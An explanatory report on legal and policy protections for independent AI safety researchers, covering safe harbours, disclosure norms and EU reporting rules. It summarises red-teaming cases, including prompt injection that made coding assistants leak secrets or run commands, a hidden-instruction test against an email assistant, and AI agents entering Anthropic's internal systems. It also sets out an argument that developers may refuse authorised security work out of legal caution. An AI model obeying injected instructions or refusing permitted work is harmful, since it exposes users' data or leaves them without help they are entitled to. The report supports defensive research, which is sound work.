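In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters, but found that the harms researchers complained of "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of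 the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

Perlmutter's account of what an exemption can do is hard to fault. A copyright exemption will not restore the student's account if the chatbot company closes it. Klyman and colleagues had themselves written that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the CFAA.

Some supporters welcomed part of the decision. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that common AI trustworthiness research techniques do not violate section 1201. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the final rule did so. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201, the researcher can now cite that confirmation. It is weaker than an exemption, though, because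 a judge must apply an exemption but can disagree with the Office's reading of the law.

The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. The Office has since sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview does not list the subjects of all ten, so confirming whether any class covers AI research requires the full notice of 28 October. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so AI researchers who are not in this round will probably have to wait until 2030.

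The existing exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it, and the Office intends to recommend renewing every listed exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

### Terms of service and account suspension

A student who breaks an AI company's terms of use to study its system is much more likely to lose her account than to be sued. A company suing her for breach of contract would normally have to show that she had cost it money, and a study of 200 conversations costs very little. Suspending her account costs the company almost nothing, doesn't require a court's approval and may happen automatically. The suspension ends her study and may cut her off from the conversations she needs as evidence.

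In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman and colleagues found that a year later few had done much to keep that promise, and that the companies' terms of service still prohibited safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a 2024 review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Some companies have loosened their rules since that review. Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks, for example, invites work that a general ban on bypassing safeguards would forbid.

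Some companies also give explicit permission to researchers they choose. These researchers have little to fear from the terms of service, but the company controls what they study. OpenAI, for example, selects outside testers through an application process, commissions their work and decides who gets which task, according to CyberScoop. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, a researcher who campaigns for better protection, said that people outside these programmes fear losing their accounts, which has happened at many companies, and may also fear losing the chance of a job at the companies they study.

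Even a permissive policy can conflict with good research methods. Anthropic's disclosure policy for conventional vulnerabilities allows only actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One leaked chat proves that the vulnerability exists, but the student needs many more attempts to estimate how often chats leak. She should ask the company in advance how many attempts it will accept.

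In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for "a safe harbor for ...". They pointed out that company promises, established disclosure rules and the Justice Department's policy protect people who test ordinary software, while people who study AI safety have few such protections.

The campaign behind the letter asked for two promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue or prosecute good-faith researchers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. A company that makes only the legal promise can still stop the research by suspending accounts. In the student's case, the legal promise would remove the threat over the leaked chat, but her account would still be closed. With only the technical promise, she could finish her research, but the company could then sue her over the results.

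A company can more easily keep a promise not to sue researchers than a promise not to suspend their accounts, because its lawyers decide whether to sue, while suspensions often come from automatic systems that flag the behaviour a jailbreak test involves. The organisers therefore suggested that a university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could set up a proper appeal against suspensions. An appeal that takes six months would not help much, since the company might have replaced the model by then.

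A company's permission also gives researchers more legal protection than a promise not to sue. The CFAA forbids access without authorisation, so a researcher who stays within what the company has authorised has a strong defence against prosecutors as well as the company. However, Klyman and colleagues report that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

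The same paper recommended that Congress amend the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to cover generative AI services. The bill contained a safe harbour for social media research but, as drafted, probably did not apply to those services.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbour

HackerOne has offered its customers standard safe-harbour wording for conventional security research since 2022. On 20 January 2026 it added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which also covers tests of safety bypasses, unintended output and other model behaviour. The broader coverage matters for someone like the student, whose dieting test might not count as security research.

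According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts the framework promises to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it
- give researchers a limited exemption from terms of service that would otherwise prohibit the work
- support researchers if somebody else makes a legal claim against them over authorised research.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance says a company should not decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established best practice. Protection should not depend on the researcher having accepted certain terms when she sent the report, and the company cannot remove it retroactively. These rules protect a researcher if the company becomes less friendly after she reports an embarrassing flaw. But HackerOne names no arbitrator, so a dispute could still end up in court.

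The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the student's email assistant runs on a rented model, the assistant's maker can promise not to sue her, but it cannot stop the model's developer from suing her or cutting off access. Adopting the framework also does not add to the products that a company lets outsiders test.

The promise about terms of service is less clear than the promise not to sue. A "limited exemption" should at least mean that the company will not treat an authorised test as a breach of contract, but it does not clearly commit the company to keeping the account open. A careful researcher should therefore ask about suspension before starting.

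The code-hosting company GitHub promises in its bug-bounty terms not to take civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations, and not to report them to the police. It will share a researcher's findings with another affected company only after that company has promised not to take legal action against her, and it needs her written permission before it passes on her name. HackerOne's framework instead offers researchers support after a claim arises.

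It is difficult to tell how many companies have adopted the AI framework, because HackerOne puts a badge on the page of each programme that has, but there does not seem to be a public list. Its announcement names Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as customers, but does not say whether they have adopted this safe harbour. HackerOne switches on its conventional safe harbour by default for new programmes, whereas companies have to opt in to the AI version, and adoption of the AI version will probably be lower for that reason alone. Companies that have opted in need HackerOne's staff to turn it off.

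### State AI laws

American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills generally require large developers to publish safety plans, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable, but none contains a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

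Disclose.io is mainly concerned with people who use AI models to test other software, such as a security consultant who asks a model to sort scan results. The student's position is slightly different because she is testing the AI system itself. But she may also want a model's help, for example to write the hidden instructions for her email test, and the model might refuse.

State bills and laws differ in how they describe the danger that developers have to plan for. A Michigan bill and an Illinois bill that has been stuck in committee since April 2025 refer to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Neither distinguishes a criminal from a consultant whose client has hired her to break in. California, New York, Connecticut and a later Illinois law refer instead to a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight". That wording excludes most work that a person directs,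 but it may still cover an AI agent that carries out an authorised test by itself.

Connecticut is the only state whose definition deals with permission. It defines a cyberattack as access to a computer, system or network that:

1. happens without authorisation or goes beyond the authorisation given, and
2. impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system.

Under this definition, the consultant's authorised test is not a cyberattack, even if it crashes her client's server, but the same test without the client's permission would be. Disclose.io recommends the Connecticut wording to other states. The wording excludes authorised tests from the risk that developers must plan for, but it is not a safe harbour, because it does not prevent a developer from treating such a test as misuse and blocking it.

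The definition also leaves out breaches that harm only confidentiality. Someone who breaks in and copies private messages without changing anything has not impaired integrity or availability. The leaked chat would therefore not be a cyberattack in Connecticut, with or without permission, though it could still violate computer-misuse law.

The laws could still restrict research indirectly, though Disclose.io labels this an inference because none of the bills orders developers to restrict researchers. Suppose a state requires a developer to write down how it will reduce the risk of cyberattacks. The developer cannot easily tell whether a request about breaking into a network comes from a consultant or a criminal, and it has more to lose by helping the criminal than by refusing the consultant. It may therefore refuse both and cite its legal duty as the reason.

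The bills cover only disasters, and no ordinary security test comes near their thresholds. The Michigan bill applies to events that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California and the states with similar wording set the casualty threshold at 50 and use the same damage figure. Disclose.io argues that the bills still affect ordinary testing, because developers comply in advance by restricting abilities that might contribute to a disaster, and a model that can help attack a power station can also help test a small business's website.

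The inference is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. AI companies already refused requests for help with attacks before states drafted these bills, so refusals today do not show that the law had an effect. Better evidence would be a rise in refusals of clearly authorised work after a law took effect, especially if the company cited that law as the reason in its safety plan.

### Britain and Belgium

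Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating such a defence for researchers who follow certain safeguards. His speech did not itself change the law. Without a statutory defence, someone testing a British company's system has to rely on the company's permission or on prosecutors deciding that the case is not worth bringing.

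Since 2023, Belgian law has let people who look for vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission avoid criminal liability if they intend no harm, do no more than they need to, and promptly report what they find to the owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency. They also may not publish the vulnerability without the agency's consent.

The Belgian law gives researchers more certainty than a company's promise, because the company cannot withdraw the law's protection after an embarrassing report. In return, researchers give the agency control over publication. This is probably better than giving the company control, since the agency has no product to protect, but a cautious agency could still delay a warning for a long time.

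The Belgian protection also fits conventional vulnerabilities better than behavioural flaws. It would help the student if she were testing the leak of another customer's chat, but it does little for the dieting test, where her main problem is the suspended account. A Belgian criminal defence also wouldn't prevent an American company from suing her in the United States.

### Whether a safe harbour shelters misuse

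Companies reasonably worry that safe harbours could make it harder to stop misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can claim to be testing its safeguards, and may use exactly the same words as a researcher. A company that has promised not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts might hesitate to stop that person.

Klyman and colleagues argue that safety testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. The point about strict rules is good, but the claim of no additional risk is overstated, because a test can produce dangerous material that did not exist before, and a careless researcher can lose control of it.

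Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, take the worry more seriously. Their report is mostly about professional auditors who get confidential access to AI companies, but the protections they recommend also cover independent researchers. They propose these conditions:

- The researcher tests in good faith and under published rules.
- She discloses responsibly, does not take or misuse sensitive information, and does not otherwise break the law.
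- The protection covers both legal claims and account suspensions.
- There is no blanket immunity. She has to show that she met the conditions, and a decision about this can come after the event if there is a dispute.

Someone who wants help with a weapon would violate these conditions as soon as they used the answer or passed it on. They would also gain little from a promise not to sue, since they already risk prosecution for a crime far more serious than breaking a chatbot's terms. The threat of a lawsuit mostly discourages people who give their real names and publish their results. The conditions therefore answer the objection fairly well for legal claims.

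The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to defend, because the company has to act before it knows who the user is. Suppose that a company's filters flag 10,000 accounts for apparent jailbreaks, and that 50 of them belong to researchers. If a reviewer recognises 95% of the researchers and wrongly accepts 2% of the other users, the company would restore about 48 researchers' accounts and 199 others, so roughly four in five restored accounts would not belong to researchers. Most of those other users would probably be curious or bored, but a few might be dangerous.

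Checking people in advance works much better. If half of those who apply for research status are real researchers and the reviewer is equally accurate, about 98% of those accepted will be researchers. These figures are invented, but advance checks do better whenever researchers are a tiny share of the people whom filters flag.

Advance checks also have a drawback. A company that knows who is testing its product can watch the researcher or treat her account differently, so she may not see what ordinary customers see. A university or another outside body could vet researchers and give the company only a code for each account, but the company would still know which accounts to watch.

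The sensible rule probably depends on the subject of the test. If a student tests how an AI system responds to questions about dieting, the results wouldn't help an attacker, so the company could safely let her finish and verify her explanation later. If a test could produce instructions for a biological weapon, the company should be able to block it immediately and require vetting before it continues, but still promise not to sue someone who reported a failure responsibly. For cases in between, a temporary suspension with a review within, say, three working days would be a tolerable compromise.

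Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm within the scope of an audit. For example, an auditor might carelessly approve a medical chatbot that then injures patients. If the law fully protected the auditor and the developer could use the audit as a defence, the patients would have nobody to sue. But auditors with no protection may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because a developer could sue them over an honest report that lowered its share price. A safe harbour should therefore protect auditors from that kind of lawsuit without excusing careless work.

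Companies can adopt most of these conditions without legislation. They can publish what outsiders may test, provide a reporting channel that covers more than security, and promise not to retaliate. Researchers would have to prove that they met the conditions, so they should keep a copy of the rules published on the day of the test and records of what they did.

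## Public accountability against company and researcher interests

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits still has to decide whether publishing a flaw would do the public enough good to justify the harm. Neither she nor the company is an ideal judge of this, because publication usually hurts the company and benefits the researcher.

### What the public gains

If the student publishes her finding about the leaky email assistant, a law firm choosing an assistant can ask each maker whether a stranger's message could make its product forward clients' mail. Customers already using the leaky assistant can turn off its ability to send mail until the maker fixes the flaw.

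Publishing a flaw also puts pressure on the software's maker to fix it. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Fixes were available for five flaws that the firm had identified publicly, but many that it had reported only privately still had none. Publicity may not explain the whole difference, because researchers often wait to publish until a fix is ready, and some of the five may have become public because vendors had already fixed them.

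Buyers can use published findings to compare vendors, but a count of flaws alone is misleading because a vendor that discourages testing could have the fewest. If one vendor has fixed 36 of its 40 published flaws and another has fixed 1 of 4, the first has probably attracted more testers and is clearly better at fixing flaws.

Courts and legislators also need evidence that doesn't come from the company. If the assistant leaks a patient's medical letters a year after the student's report, the patient's lawyer can use the report to show that the maker had been warned. A single report is less useful to a legislator, but similar findings about several vendors would suggest that the problem goes beyond one careless company.

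### What publication costs

The most serious risk of publishing a flaw is that attackers may use it before the company has repaired it. This risk depends on how much detail the researcher publishes. A report that an assistant can leak email to strangers gives attackers a useful hint, but if it includes a message that causes the leak, they can copy the attack.

Publication can also expose trade secrets, such as the design of a filter or plans for an unreleased model. A company has a legitimate commercial interest in protecting these even when secrecy doesn't benefit users. Researchers can usually leave them out, because customers don't need to read a company's internal plans to know that an outsider could access them.

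A minor flaw can also cause unnecessary alarm. The headline on Matthews's article refers to flaws in "Anthropic tech", but the flaws were in software built on Anthropic's standard, including a product from Amazon Web Services. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Someone who read only the headline might stop using Claude but keep using the affected software.

### Which company requests protect users

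A company that asks a researcher to stay silent nearly always says it is protecting its customers, and often it is. One way to check is to offer to leave either the company's name or the attack method out of the published report. A company worried about attackers should want the method left out, so one that would rather have its name removed is probably worried about its reputation.

| Company's request | When it helps users | When it mainly helps the company |
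|---|---|---|
| More time | Engineers are working on a repair and have a date for it | Nobody has started, or the date keeps moving |
| No technical details | People could copy the attack while customers are exposed | The ban also covers the fact that the flaw existed |
| A lower severity rating | The company shows which data the attacker could not reach | It calls the flaw minor and gives no evidence |
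| Action against a tester who broke the rules | The tester read or copied customers' data | The company ignored similar conduct until there was bad press |

Many requests come from both motives. The maker of the email assistant might want 30 more days because the repair is difficult and because a large customer is about to renew its contract. The student can reasonably agree if the company shows her progress on the repair, even if the contract is also a reason for the delay.

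### What disclosure does to share prices

Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal published the standard estimate of what disclosure costs vendors in 2007, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They collected 147 announcements about 18 listed software vendors, mostly from newspapers and CERT/CC, covering 1999 to 2004. For each one, they estimated how the vendor's shares normally moved with the market and calculated the difference on the day of the announcement:

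abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If α is 0 and β is 1, the model predicts a 1% rise when the market rises by 1%. A vendor whose shares rise by only 0.4% then has an abnormal return of −0.6%.

Vendors' stock had an average abnormal return of about −0.6% when a flaw was announced, a loss of roughly $860 million in market value per announcement. Very large vendors presumably raise the dollar average, so the percentage is the better guide. Vendors lost more if the flaw was severe, if they were small or had strong competitors, and if they had no patch ready. The patch result is the most useful for disclosure policy, because a vendor could reduce its loss by repairing the flaw before publication.

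This is decent evidence that investors punished vendors for insecure software, but the sample leaned towards flaws that newspapers reported, and an obscure bug probably costs a vendor much less. A fall in share price over a day or so may also reverse. And a loss to shareholders is not necessarily a loss to society, since some of the vendor's customers may move to a safer competitor.

The estimate is hard to apply to AI companies. A private company has no daily share price, so the cost would appear in lost contracts or a worse funding round, which outsiders rarely see. A large listed company's share price also reflects its many other products. If a chatbot makes up 5% of a company's value and a scandal destroys a tenth of the chatbot's value, the shares should fall by only 0.5%.

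The effect of announcements on Anthropic's share price has only recently become measurable, because its main class of shares had no public market before its offering, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. By late November investors valued the company at about $2 trillion, so a 0.6% fall would reduce its value by about $12 billion. But *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports a drop about 17 times that size on the second day of trading, during a wider sell-off of AI shares. If Anthropic's shares typically moved by 4% a day for unrelated reasons, about 170 announcements would be needed to distinguish an average fall of 0.6% from chance at the usual 95% level.

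Anthropic expects safety problems to be expensive. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the company's filing and include reputational harm if its models develop faster than its safety measures. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how large the cost would be. Still, they give investors a reason to read outside researchers' findings.

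### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

On the day Anthropic filed to sell its shares, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The Post had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. Among the sources used here, the fullest account of the Post's findings is a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

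Cathedral ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty and got in through other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, HR and IT. It did not have to defeat Claude's safeguards. The agents reached:

- meeting transcripts and internal messages, including Slack discussions of advanced models
- details of salaries and job offers
- business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records.

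According to Anthropic, the researchers did not reach its source code, its model weights (the trained numbers needed to copy a model) or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

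Anthropic deserves credit for detecting the intrusion before the report arrived. However, the company claims to have detected only "some" of the activity, and its public statement does not give the time between the agents' entry and the first alert. An intruder who did not intend to report the intrusion might have copied the salary records during that time.

The two companies agree that the intrusion happened but disagree about most of what it means.

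| | Cathedral's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Its agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| Importance | Ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |
| Conduct | It kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with research best practice | It broke some bounty rules and did not disclose everything it did |

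Both accounts of the speed can be true. If Cathedral failed for three days and then succeeded in 12 hours with the business software, the whole attempt took 84 hours. The 12-hour figure makes better publicity, but the 84-hour figure better reflects how hard Anthropic was to get into. Even 84 hours would be quick for a foreign intelligence service that could spend months on the attempt.

Anthropic has the better case about the importance of the data Cathedral actually accessed. Salary records and Slack messages are sensitive, but they would not let a rival run Claude. Cathedral's broader warning is still reasonable, because a spy could use internal messages to learn who has access to the weights and then target those people. It is unknown whether that would have worked.

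The argument about conduct is the hardest to settle from outside. Anthropic lets testers do no more than they need to prove a vulnerability, so it matters how many salary records Cathedral opened, but neither side has published the number. Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure concerns security as well as reputation, because a company cannot be sure that it has closed every route, or warn everyone affected, if the tester leaves out part of what it did. An independent reviewer could check both complaints by comparing Anthropic's logs with the records of Cathedral's agents.

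The bounty also could not settle every question of permission. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorised programme, but Anthropic can only authorise tests of systems it controls. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers whose software it exploited, which was responsible, but telling suppliers after a test is not the same as getting their permission first.

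The Post asked Alex Stamos, a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, to review the draft. He thought the researchers had found significant problems. He considered outside applications connected to a company's systems a risk for everyone and hard to manage, but thought Anthropic could have done better. His judgement is probably the fairest of those reported, although he isn't entirely disinterested. He is chief information security officer of Cognition, whose coding agent competes with Anthropic's.

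Cathedral had far more to gain, because a quick break-in at a famous AI company was excellent advertising for a months-old firm selling AI security. Cyber Daily's *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (2026) names Cathedral's founders as Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein, all former engineers at the US Department of Government Efficiency, and reports that the firm was seeking government contracts. OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) puts the firm's funding at $160 million and describes a business that covers both attack and defence.

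In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) reports that at least three federal agencies had hired Cathedral. He quotes an unnamed Trump official who said that if "a bunch of kids" could carry out the intrusion, the Chinese might not be far behind. The worry may be sincere, but the official is a poor independent source on how serious the intrusion was, because the administration was a Cathedral customer and had clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models.

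Anthropic confirmed the intrusion despite having strong reasons to deny it, so these interests do not cast doubt on whether it happened. They matter for the claims that only Cathedral makes, especially that it took no more data than it needed. The timing of the story is inconclusive. Publishing on the day of the share filing drew more attention, but Cathedral says it had reported its findings to Anthropic earlier that month, and there is no evidence that it knew the filing date.

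### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, took a more open approach in August 2025, publishing findings almost daily in his "Month of AI Bugs". Most involved prompt injection in AI coding assistants. In the more serious cases, an attacker could make an assistant leak a programmer's secrets or run commands on the programmer's computer. The format goes back to HD Moore's Month of Browser Bugs in 2006.

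A daily series may sound like full and immediate disclosure, but Rehberger had reported the flaws privately beforehand. Their status differed when he published:

| Product | Status at publication |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed about two months earlier |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | Fix released the same day |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed, but without a public advisory |
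| Devin (Cognition) | No confirmed fix more than 120 days after the report |
| Windsurf | No confirmed fix after nearly three months. The company had acknowledged the report and then stopped replying |

All six products had a similar kind of weakness, so a flaw alone is little evidence that its maker was careless. A programmer choosing a coding assistant could learn more from how the companies responded. Cognition owned both of the products that had no confirmed fix, though it inherited the Windsurf problem when it bought Windsurf in July 2025, after Rehberger's report.

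Publishing the unfixed flaws exposed users of Devin and Windsurf. But after months without a fix, more silence would mostly have kept those users from taking precautions, such as running the assistant where it could not reach their passwords. Publishing a complete working attack would be harder to defend than publishing a warning, since a warning would have been enough for most users.

In October 2025, after the repairs had been made, Amazon published a security bulletin that referred to Rehberger's posts and told customers about the problems in Amazon Q and in Kiro, another of its coding tools. The series therefore got customers an official notice, but it did less to stop the same flaws from spreading. Google's Antigravity coding tool, released in November 2025, used technology licensed from Windsurf, and Rehberger found that it had inherited weaknesses he had reported to Windsurf in May.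 Google publicly listed such problems as known issues.

The series cannot show how much publicity speeds up repairs, because most vendors in the table had finished them before Rehberger published. They may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or they may have had competent security teams.

Rehberger's findings were easier to check than Cathedral's. He tested products that anyone could buy, spending about $500 of his own money on Devin, and other people could repeat his work without entering private systems. Only Anthropic and Cathedral have the records that would settle the dispute between them.

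### Researchers' own interests

Researchers also have a personal stake in how they disclose flaws. A security firm gains from making a flaw sound dangerous, and from choosing a famous target over an obscure product with worse security. An academic may delay a warning until a conference accepts the paper. Someone hoping for a bounty or a job may stay silent for too long, which is less visible than exaggeration but can do more harm. Rehberger stood to build his reputation by publishing daily posts for a month.

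Researchers can profit directly when the share price of a company they investigate falls. In 2016 the security firm MedSec took its findings about St. Jude Medical's heart devices to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet against St. Jude's shares. MedSec stood to earn more if the shares fell, and they dropped by about 5% on the day Muddy Waters published the findings. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the equipment had vulnerabilities, though it knew of no patients harmed by attacks.

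MedSec was right that the devices had vulnerabilities, but its arrangement rewarded it for frightening investors, which gave it a strong motive to exaggerate. Patients could not get rid of their implants as easily as investors could sell their shares. The same strategy is now possible with Anthropic. The company is valued at $2 trillion, so even a small percentage fall in its value is large enough to tempt someone to try it.

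Researchers should therefore state who paid for the work, whether they sell a related product, and whether they or their backers will gain if the company's shares fall. Cathedral's statement would include its federal contracts. An honest researcher loses almost nothing by disclosing this, and readers can see which claims somebody else needs to check. Disclosure doesn't settle how far regulators should discount findings from interested sources.

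### Terms that serve both sides

Companies and researchers want different things from disclosure, but they can agree on some terms before either knows how embarrassing a particular flaw will be.

A time limit gives both sides a date to plan around, and it should apply to flaws reported to a company as well as those the company reports to others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic will hold other vendors to 30 days for serious flaws from 2027. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to justify an open-ended wait for conventional flaws in its own products.

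Redaction works best if it hides the method of attack but leaves the date, the product, the severity and whether the flaw has been fixed public. Cathedral withheld the names of the software suppliers for security reasons, which made sense while their products were vulnerable. Anthropic has since resumed using the software because the suppliers confirmed repairs. If those suppliers fixed the flaws on their own servers, other customers are already safe, but if customers have to install an update, they need to know which product to update. A redaction should therefore have an end date or a condition for lifting it.

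Researchers should also keep the right to notify authorities, which the broad NDAs in some bounties appear to deny them. This benefits the company too, since a researcher who can alert a competent agency has less reason to go to a newspaper. An agency that carries out its own cyber operations might prefer to leave a flaw unfixed, so a civilian body responsible for cyber defence is a safer default contact.

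Published totals of reports and fixes would let the public judge a company without seeing any individual attack. They would also protect a company with a good record from being judged by its worst week. To be useful, the totals need to include rejected reports and flaws that are still open. Suppose a company repairs nine flaws in 10 days each and leaves a tenth open for 300 days. If it counts only finished repairs, it can accurately report an average repair time of 10 days while leaving out the flaw that customers most need to know about. The company should therefore also publish the age of its oldest open report and let an outsider check a sample of rejected reports.

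## How findings reach governments

A researcher who is free to contact the authorities still needs one that accepts her kind of finding. Legislators wrote most AI reporting rules for companies whose products have already caused harm. Outsiders who notice a danger before it causes harm can often send a report, but they rarely have a right to an answer. The student can report the leaky email assistant through several official channels, but the biologist has almost nowhere official to report the universal jailbreak.

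### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The complainant does not have to be a victim or a customer. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and does not require a separate investigation of each complaint. This right has applied since 2 August 2026.

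The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and many flaws are not breaches. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or later. The Act's bans already apply, including one on AI that exploits people's age in a way likely to cause significant harm. The student could complain under that ban about the chatbot that encourages teenagers to skip meals. But she would have to show that it materially distorts teenagers' behaviour, which is difficult because her test used a researcher posing as a teenager.

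Data-protection law is more useful for the email leak. Someone whose personal data a company mishandles can complain to a data protection authority, and can go to court if the authority does not report on the complaint's progress within three months. The company normally has 72 hours to tell the authority about a personal data breach. A leak of a real customer's mail would be a much stronger example of harm than a leak between the student's own two test accounts.

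### The AI Office and the scientific panel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Only companies that build a model into their own products have the right to complain about its developer, so this right is narrower than the one under Article 85. The maker of the email assistant could complain about the company that provides its model, but the student could not.

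A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons and may include information it gathered itself, so a researcher could try to interest a panel member in her evidence. The panel does not have to answer her, and the Commission is not required to act on an alert.

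The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely through society, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can use them before anyone is hurt.

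Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A jailbreak that nobody has misused does not count as a serious incident, however dangerous it might be. Makers of high-risk systems have a similar duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

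### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory must send its first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Signatories also agree to consider helping users and other third parties report incidents to the company or the authorities.

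The Code offers independent evaluators more than most company policies do. Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, to its written reasoning if available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the test material without permission. An exception covers models that are at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

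Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Evaluators keep this protection if they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data
- do not use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- do not use findings to threaten anyone
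- follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The limit is shorter than Transluce's 60 days, and the NDAs in the biological bounties have no end date. OpenAI and Anthropic may see no conflict between those NDAs and the limit, because bounty participants are not necessarily evaluators under the Code. The exception could also justify withholding a working biological jailbreak, though it would hardly justify withholding the mere fact that a safeguard had failed.

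The company chooses the evaluators, which weakens these promises, and the Code gives a rejected applicant no appeal. An evaluator who suffers retaliation could tell the AI Office, but the Code does not give her a claim for compensation.

Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected a developer's employees and contractors when they report breaches of the AI Act. It would probably cover a hired tester who learned of a breach through the job, but not a student with an ordinary user account.

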